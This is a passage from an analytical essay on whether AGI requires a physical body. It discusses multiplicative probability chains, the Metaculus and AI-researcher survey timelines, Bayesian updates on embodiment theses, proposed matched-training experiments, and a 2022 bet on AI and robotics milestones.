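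They based the 60% largely on cost and numbers. Trucks and machine tools last roughly 10,000 to 30,000 hours, so they assumed a robot would last 20,000. If $10 of the $25 an hour pays for the body and $15 for the computing, the body can cost up to $200,000. They thought Boston Dynamics might charge about that much for Atlas, while Tesla was talking of $20,000 for Optimus.

To estimate how many robots would be needed, they imagined AGI doing the work of 10% of the world's workers, or 500 million people each working 2,000 hours a year. If 80% of that work needs a robot, robots would have to work 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 working hours, factories would have to make 40 million a year.

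That would be almost 80 times IDC's forecast for humanoid shipments in 2030. But if shipments then kept growing by 75% a year, they would pass 40 million in 2038. Growth that fast may well not last, but the deadline is five years later. Robots' limited skill now looks like a bigger obstacle than their price or number.

Because it concerns L, the step about fast learning is closer to the strong thesis. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn nearly everything important by acting, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef that learns by baking a hundred soufflés one after another takes as long to learn as a human chef. If AGI had to learn every profession this way, the algorithms might exist by 2043, but artificial chemists and lawyers wouldn't arrive until 2073.

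They considered three ways around this: realistic simulations, huge collections of recorded human work, and many machines that practice at once and share what they learn. They thought success was unlikely and said that even 40% might be too high. That estimate now looks too low for simple manual tasks, since Nvidia's and Generalist's robots can learn some new ones from a few minutes of demonstrations, but nobody has shown the same for a whole profession.

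The robot step has little effect on the result. Removing it raises the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.40% to 0.67%, and removing the fast-learning step as well raises it to about 1.7%. Removing only the step about the cost of running AGI would raise it more, to 2.5%. The 0.4% estimate therefore mostly reflects doubts about things other than robots, which makes it weak evidence that AGI has to wait for them.

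A forecaster can also combine the two methods. Someone who uses a cognitive definition and thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI needs robots should enter 96% for the robot step, rather than 60%, because 90% × 100% + 10% × 60% = 96%.

### Why long chains give low answers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low result. Even if each step had an 80% chance, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. This calculation is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Critics of the essay doubted both conditions.

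One critic argued that good progress in one area can make up for poor progress in another. Suppose five random quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average. Someone who assumes their sum can be above average only if all five are will put the chance at 1 in 32, or about 3%, when it is actually 50%. Robots are a good example, because a very capable AI might do useful work with today's robots, while a weaker one would need much better ones.

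The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. For example, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster in a world on its way to AGI, and their 46% reflects this. They also said they had kept the steps general enough to cover many routes. This is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored correlation, but not to the point about substitution, because the robots must still meet a fixed standard however good the AI is.

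One of the authors doubted that existing robot bodies could do most jobs, even with human-level AGI controlling them. The evidence was that companies hardly use remotely operated robots, although plenty of people would steer one for $1 an hour. That suggests a limit on what today's robots can do cheaply, but the RoboDojo trials showed that the main limit for some work is control.

Another critic pointed out that the chain includes five unlucky events that could derail AGI but no lucky ones that could speed it up. An international race, an investment boom, or scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI could each put the world back on course. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%; if each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. The authors accepted that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

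The 14% is probably too high for the 5% chances assumed. As the critic recognized, an investment boom alone may not be enough if the world would otherwise miss the deadline by decades. But the exercise shows that a very small probability estimate is fragile, because one overlooked route can be more likely than the whole chain.

Automated research is the most important such route. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that all the forecasters in their group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If they are right, automated research would improve the prospects for algorithms, learning methods, cheaper computing and robot control at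 the same time. It wouldn't prevent a war, and factories would still take time to build.

### The 38 months between two Metaculus questions

Forecasts for AGI with and without a robot task might seem to reveal how much time robots add. Metaculus has a question about "weakly general" AI, with no robot task, and another about general AI, which includes the model car among its four criteria. On October 26, 2026, they stood as follows:

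| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The medians are 38 months apart, but the questions differ in more than the robot task. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the general question also has a harder Turing test and requires expertise in many fields. Some forecasters may expect the Turing test to be the last requirement met, in which case the model car task adds no time to their forecasts.

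Different people may also have answered the two questions, and subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the typical forecaster's estimate of the delay. Some of the forecasts also look out of date, because a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell before late September 2026, a date that had already passed.

The median for the general question also moves a lot. In March 2026 it was September 2032, and it came forward by 22 months over about the next seven months. The Decoder reported that it had earlier moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. A 38-month gap between two such forecasts is too unstable to treat as a measurement.

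A better test would ask the same forecasters the general question twice, once with the model car requirement and once without it. If the median without it were June 2029 (an invented date), the requirement would account for 17 of the 38 months. Even then, the test would measure only how much later the forecast is when the definition of AGI includes physical work, not whether these forecasters think a machine has to learn through a body.

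### All tasks and all occupations

The survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace contains a far larger gap. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report forecasts that 2,778 researchers made in October 2023:

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2037 | 2116 |

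Both the 2047 and 2116 dates cover physical work, because "every task" already includes plumbing and surgery. The 69 years between them therefore shouldn't be read as the time needed to turn a thinking machine into one that can do physical jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, attributes the later date partly to the need for economic deployment. That doesn't fit the survey either, because researchers were instructed in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption.

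Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. They don't know the cause but suspect that the way they asked the questions had an effect. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

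The wording of a single question also has a large effect on forecasts. Half the researchers estimated the chance that machines could do every task by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half estimated the years in which that chance would reach given levels, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

The date of 2116 also depends on how the answers were analysed. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Researchers given fixed years were usually asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years away, so their curves had to be extended well beyond the years they were asked about.

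These forecasts are now more than three years old. The *FAQ* in which AI Impacts defends its survey's methods says that a 2024 edition took place and that results were coming soon. But in early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 figures as the most recent from a large survey of experts. They are a useful record of what researchers believed before most of today's AI systems existed, but they don't include an estimate of how long a need for robots would delay AGI.

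### Counting the same doubt twice

Experts can give late dates for AGI even when the definition leaves robots out. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it could cost up to five times as much to run as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of prediction.

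A forecaster who starts from the experts' median of 2050 and adds ten years because AGI needs a body may be counting the same doubt twice. Some of the experts may have chosen a late date because they think a machine without physical experience will lack common sense, so 2050 may already include part of the delay. The published medians don't show how many experts reasoned this way, so the forecaster can't simply subtract the part counted twice.

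The same mistake can enter the mixture. The 70% in the 2035 example is the chance of AGI if neither thesis is true. A published forecast is usually a total, which already reflects whatever its makers believe about bodies. Suppose a forecaster finds a published figure of 55%, from people who share the weights in the example, and uses it in place of the 70%:

10% × 10% + 30% × 40% + 60% × 55% = 46%

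The forecast has fallen another nine points without any new reason for doubt. The forecaster should either keep the 55% or work backwards from it to the chance of AGI if neither thesis is true. With the other numbers unchanged, that chance is (55% − 13%) ÷ 60% = 70%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to make a similar mistake. When a critic asked what their 60% for algorithms meant, one of them described it as the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. But the next two steps cover whether AGI can learn quickly enough and run cheaply enough, so slow learning and expensive computing each lower the forecast twice. They also cite the slow progress of walking robots and self-driving cars as evidence that an important algorithm is missing. If that algorithm arrived, robots should improve, so the chance for the robot step ought to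 be higher than today's robots suggest, though they did allow for some acceleration there.

The same care is needed when correcting for a general tendency to predict AI progress too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. A forecaster who finds this convincing should raise the probability of early AGI given that neither thesis is true, and raise the other conditional probabilities only as far as faster digital progress would also bring forward robots, simulators or learning from video. Misjudging the speed of progress isn't in itself a reason to change the weights.

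One piece of evidence can still properly change two numbers in the mixture. For instance, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might lower a forecaster's confidence in the strong thesis and also raise their probability of AGI by 2035, assuming no body is needed. This isn't double counting, because the two numbers measure different things.

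## What observations would confirm or refute the claim

A forecaster should revise these weights as evidence arrives, but most news about robots isn't evidence about whether AGI needs a body. It bears on how soon good robot bodies will arrive. People often confuse the two questions, and conclude that AGI is far away when a robot drops a cup or that the lack of a body is no longer an obstacle when one folds a shirt.

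### Slow robots don't make a body necessary

Even if thinking needs no body, robots could take until 2050 to become good plumbers, because hands, motors and safety are hard problems in their own right. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts a future like this, in which AI speeds up its own development first and physical industry follows more slowly, with AI directing human workers before robots replace them. That forecast doesn't require any machine to learn through a body.

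Good robots don't refute the strong necessity thesis either. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a test that robots beat within months explains how they manage without much sense of touch. A robot can judge force by watching the rubber on its fingers bend or a knife press into bread, which he says works far better than he expected. That weakens Brooks's argument about touch and might bring T_body forward. But a defender of the thesis can accept this, because machines would then have suitable bodies to learn with sooner.

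How robots become skilled is more relevant than whether they do. If a general model with very little robot training controls a robot arm well, that counts against the strong thesis. If robots need years of their own practice and then also get better at law or mathematics, that counts in its favor.

### What to expect if each thesis is true

| Thesis | What to expect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
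|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong necessity** | AI without robot experience stops short of general intelligence, however much text, video and computing power it gets | Progress stalls, and only learning through a physical robot restarts it; skills learned on robots improve unrelated reasoning | AI trained without robot data matches people at novel, open-ended work |
| **Weak necessity** | AI needs a responsive or richly sensed world, but simulation or recordings can supply it | Progress stalls on text alone, and simulation or video restarts it as well as robots do | AI trained on text alone matches people at open-ended work, or only physical robots restart progress |
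| **Neither** | AI can become general without any such experience, and bodies matter only for physical work | AI trained on text keeps improving at non-physical work; robot practice improves only robot skills | A lasting plateau that better methods and more text can't move but experience of a world can |

"Novel, open-ended work" needs a strict definition. The mathematical results of 2026 were novel, but people chose most of the problems and a computer could check many of the answers. A harder test would give an AI six months to find a worthwhile research problem, change direction when an idea fails, and produce work that experts judge to be as good as a professional's. The AI should pass this test in several fields.

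Ma and Narayanan's hypothetical internet agent, which has to earn money by a deadline, could become another test. Whoever runs it would have to set the sum, the deadline and a computing budget in advance, and publish every message between the agent and its human helper. Success would count against the strong thesis, but much less against the weak one, because the internet responds to what the agent does.

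These tests will become harder to interpret as developers mix more kinds of data. Playground already suggests that AI companies may have begun training their general models for robots. Once a leading model has been trained on robot data, a defender of the strong thesis can credit that training for any new ability the model shows, and outsiders can't check. The evidence would be much clearer if developers disclosed how much robot data they used, or kept one version of the model trained without any.

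If AI progress plateaued, the cause could be a lack of memory or reliable feedback rather than the lack of a body. To attribute the plateau to the missing body, researchers would have to show that adding robot experience raises scores and that adding an equal amount of some other new data, such as recordings of office work, does not.

If practice with a robot improved a model's reasoning on unrelated tasks, that would be more informative than improvement on related ones. A model that has stacked crates will probably answer questions about stacking crates better, whether or not AGI needs a body. It would be much harder to explain why the model had also become better at finding a loophole in a contract.

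### Training matched models

The most direct test would be to train several copies of one model in different ways and compare them on tasks with no physical content. The copies would have the same design, the same size and the same initial training on text. Each would then get an equal amount of computing for a different kind of further training:

- **Text model:** more text.
- **Software model:** work in programs and on websites that respond to its actions.
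- **Simulation model:** practice with a simulated body.
- **Robot model:** practice with a physical robot.
- **Spectator model:** recordings of the robot model's practice.

Comparing the spectator model with the robot model repeats Held and Hein's kitten experiment with machines. Both models receive the same sensory data, but only the robot model chooses actions.

The researchers would pick the test tasks before training began, for example drafting contracts, proving theorems and planning a long investigation. They would interpret the scores like this:

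| Result on non-physical tasks | Thesis it favors |
|---|---|
| All five models do about equally well | Neither |
| The software, simulation and robot models do equally well, and better than the text model | Weak |
| The spectator model matches the robot model, and both beat the text model | Weak, because recordings are enough |
| The robot model beats all the others | Strong |

A win for the robot model would show that a body helps, but not that AGI needs one. So researchers should also measure how much extra computing the text model needs to catch up. Suppose the computing power available to developers grows fourfold each year. If the text model catches up with twice as much computing, doing without a body causes a delay of half a year. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the delay is about five years. If it never catches up at any size researchers can afford, the strong thesis becomes much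 more credible.

The experiment would have to cover several model sizes, because a small model might be unable to use experience that would help a larger one. Physical robots practice in real time, so the robot model would need either a large fleet or a long time to use as much computing as the text model.

The training described in *EmboMatrix* (2025) comes close to this test. Language models learn by acting in a simulator, not only from text. One model trained this way did 14.2% better than a strong baseline at making decisions in embodied tasks. Practice on similar tasks would be expected to produce such a gain, so the result doesn't show whether interaction improves reasoning in general. A follow-up could test both models on algebra or law.

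*Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a suitable test, because its interactive tests use only text. It compares a model built for robots with general models of similar size, such as Qwen3-8B, on long tasks that require acting, reading the result and adapting. One test gave the models new tasks from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, without further training. All the models used the same settings for generating answers, but they were trained on different data, so a difference in scores wouldn't isolate the effect of embodied experience. Household chores are also too close to a robot's work to count as unrelated reasoning.

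### What people born blind or without limbs can do

Researchers can't raise a child without a body, but they can study people who lack a sense or a limb. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes a young blind girl who used "look" and "see" sensibly. When told to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, yet she understood that sighted people use their eyes. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults knew less than sighted adults about the usual colors of objects. But they understood just as well why two stop signs should match in color while two cars needn't.

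Some theories hold that we understand another person's movement by silently imitating it in our own motor system. If so, people born with missing or severely shortened arms should have trouble understanding hand and arm movements. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested such people in eight experiments and found that they recognized, predicted and remembered these movements as well as other people did.

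These findings count against theories that tie a concept to one particular sense or movement. They are much weaker evidence about embodiment in general, because everyone studied had a body that sensed and acted. The blind girl explored by touch, and the people without full-length arms could watch others and act with the rest of their bodies. The research on color fits the weak thesis well, since blind people learn a lot about color from what sighted people say.

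### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move the weights. The forecaster estimates the likelihood of the observation under each thesis, which means how probable it would be if that thesis were true, and then calculates:

new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ the sum of these products for all the theses

Take the starting weights of 10%, 30% and 60% from the 2035 example. Suppose the observation is a major result by AI without a body, and the forecaster had judged it unlikely if the strong thesis were true. The likelihoods are invented:

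| Thesis | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight | Chance of AGI by 2035 if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Weak | 30% | 40% | 12% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 36% | 74% | 70% | 52% |
| Total | 100% | | 48.5% | 100% | | 62% |

The forecaster's confidence in the strong thesis falls by nine-tenths, but their forecast for AGI by 2035 rises only from 55% to 62%, because they had little confidence in the thesis to begin with.

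A fair test must also be able to lower the forecast. If the deadline had passed without the result, the likelihoods would have been 95%, 60% and 40%. The weights would have become about 18%, 35% and 47%, and the forecast would have fallen to 48%.

The effect would be larger if the robot model beat all the others in the matched test. If that result were 50% likely under the strong thesis and 5% likely under each of the others, the probability of the strong thesis would rise from 10% to about 53%, and the forecast would drop to 34%.

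A second result with the same likelihoods would cut the probability of the strong thesis to about 0.1%, but only if it were independent of the first. The mathematical results of 2026 came from similar models working in one subject, so together they should count as only slightly more evidence than a single result.

Some defenders of the strong thesis may have expected AI to do well at mathematics, perhaps because they think mathematics depends less on the body than other thought does. If they considered the result 60% likely under every thesis, their weights would stay at 10%, 30% and 60%, and their forecast at 55%. That is reasonable if they held this view beforehand. But anyone can say afterwards that a result was no surprise, and a thesis defended this way against every result can't support a forecast.

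Brooks's scorecard of predictions with dates is a good model, although nearly all of the predictions are about robots and technology rather than what thinking requires. A defender of the strong thesis could do the same by naming a mental ability that AI won't reach without robot experience and specifying a deadline, the training data allowed, and a probability.

### A bet that included dishes and driving

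Some people have put money on related predictions. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded in 2022 to a claim that dangerously powerful AI might be three to seven years away. They bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by a deadline. Five of the events didn't involve robots:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge;
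- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- a score above 80% on the hardest problems in the programming benchmark APPS;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion worth of hardware.

The other two were a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and Tesla software that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

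Two people accepted the bet. One bet $500 against $500 with a deadline of January 1, 2026. The other risked $1,500 to win $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. AI has since met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but apparently not the two physical ones.

To meet the dishwashing condition, a robot has to load an ordinary dishwasher, unload it and stack the dishes in a cabinet in less than 120% of a person's average time. It must start from a natural arrangement, without precise programming for that scene, and fewer than 1% of full tests may include an error that could break a dish. To be 95% confident of that error rate, a team would need about 300 tests in a row without such an error.

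None of the robots described earlier comes close to meeting all of these requirements. Epoch AI found in February 2026 that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. The best dishwasher result in its assessment was about 40% slower than a person, which is fairly near the required speed, but that robot hadn't shown the required reliability.

The driving condition is harder to judge. Compton (2026) reports Tesla's July claim in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. If a "notable incident" meant the same as a major mistake, 380,000 miles without one would be enough to pass, because the true rate would be below about one per 127,000 miles with 95% confidence.

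The bet also counts any mistake that keeps the car from its destination, or that would have led to a gross traffic violation if a person hadn't stepped in. The figures must cover normal weather and roads, and the car must in principle be able to drive between any two legal places in the United States. Tesla's robotaxis work only in certain areas.

Later figures don't settle the matter, and none of them counts mistakes as the bet defines them. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that Tesla gave the new total in December but didn't make clear whether it includes supervised driving. The bet would allow fewer than 100 major mistakes over 10 million miles. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical newsletter article, concludes from US crash reports that collisions have risen faster than miles. Some of that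 rise may come from harder driving, since the share of miles driven off highways grew from 36% to 42% in about a year.

The bet didn't test whether AGI needs a body, because any two of the seven events would have decided it, so Barnett and Besiroglu could have lost without any robot washing dishes. In a later review, Barnett called almost all the conditions poor tests. He estimated, for example, that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine calculation. He still thought only the dishwashing prediction was fundamentally right.

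The discussion under the offer is more relevant to whether AGI needs a body than the result of the bet is. Barnett wrote that he would be baffled if AGI could be near while there were still no good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots or AI that could solve mathematical word problems. One reader replied that an AGI might take over every country without being able to wash dishes. The blogger whose post had prompted the bet argued that driving and handling objects depend on video and control problems that seem unrelated to abstract reasoning.

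AI has become extremely good at mathematics while robots still struggle with dishes, so critics of the claim that AGI needs a body were right that these abilities can develop separately. This is some evidence against the strong form of the claim, but its defenders can still say that the parts of general intelligence that AI still lacks will turn out to need a body.

### The Epoch and Metaculus questions

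Denain and Rivière released a series of forecasting questions with Metaculus alongside their April 2026 study of robot production. The forecaster who announced the series has written many robotics questions on the site. In early December 2026, estimates on Metaculus for some of them were:

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By what date could general-purpose robots put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
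| Will an organization or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |

Two other questions are closer to the skills a learning machine might need. In mid-2026, 19 forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* estimated August 2030. Robots would have to connect cables inside a cramped case, a task on which Rivière and Denain judged them to have significant limits even in the laboratory. At about the same time, the forecast for Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* was 74%. That robot must learn new tasks from video and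 cost less than $20,000.

In *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, Barnett asks whether a robot will do household chores very reliably before 2030. The probability stood at 49% in December 2025.

The Metaculus estimates come from small groups and could easily shift, except for the price and video question, which had 112 forecasters. They are useful for estimating T_body, especially if AGI has to do physical work. But robots could build houses in 2032 whether or not thinking needs a body, so even correct answers to these questions wouldn't help a forecaster decide how much weight to give the strong thesis.

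A forecasting question that tests whether AGI needs a body would have to restrict how the AI learned. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, before 2030, an AI trained without data from physical or simulated robots will complete a six-month research project of its own choosing that expert judges rate as highly as a professional's. Each forecaster would give one probability assuming the strong thesis is true and another assuming it is false. These probabilities, recorded before the result is known, would be the likelihoods for a Bayesian update.
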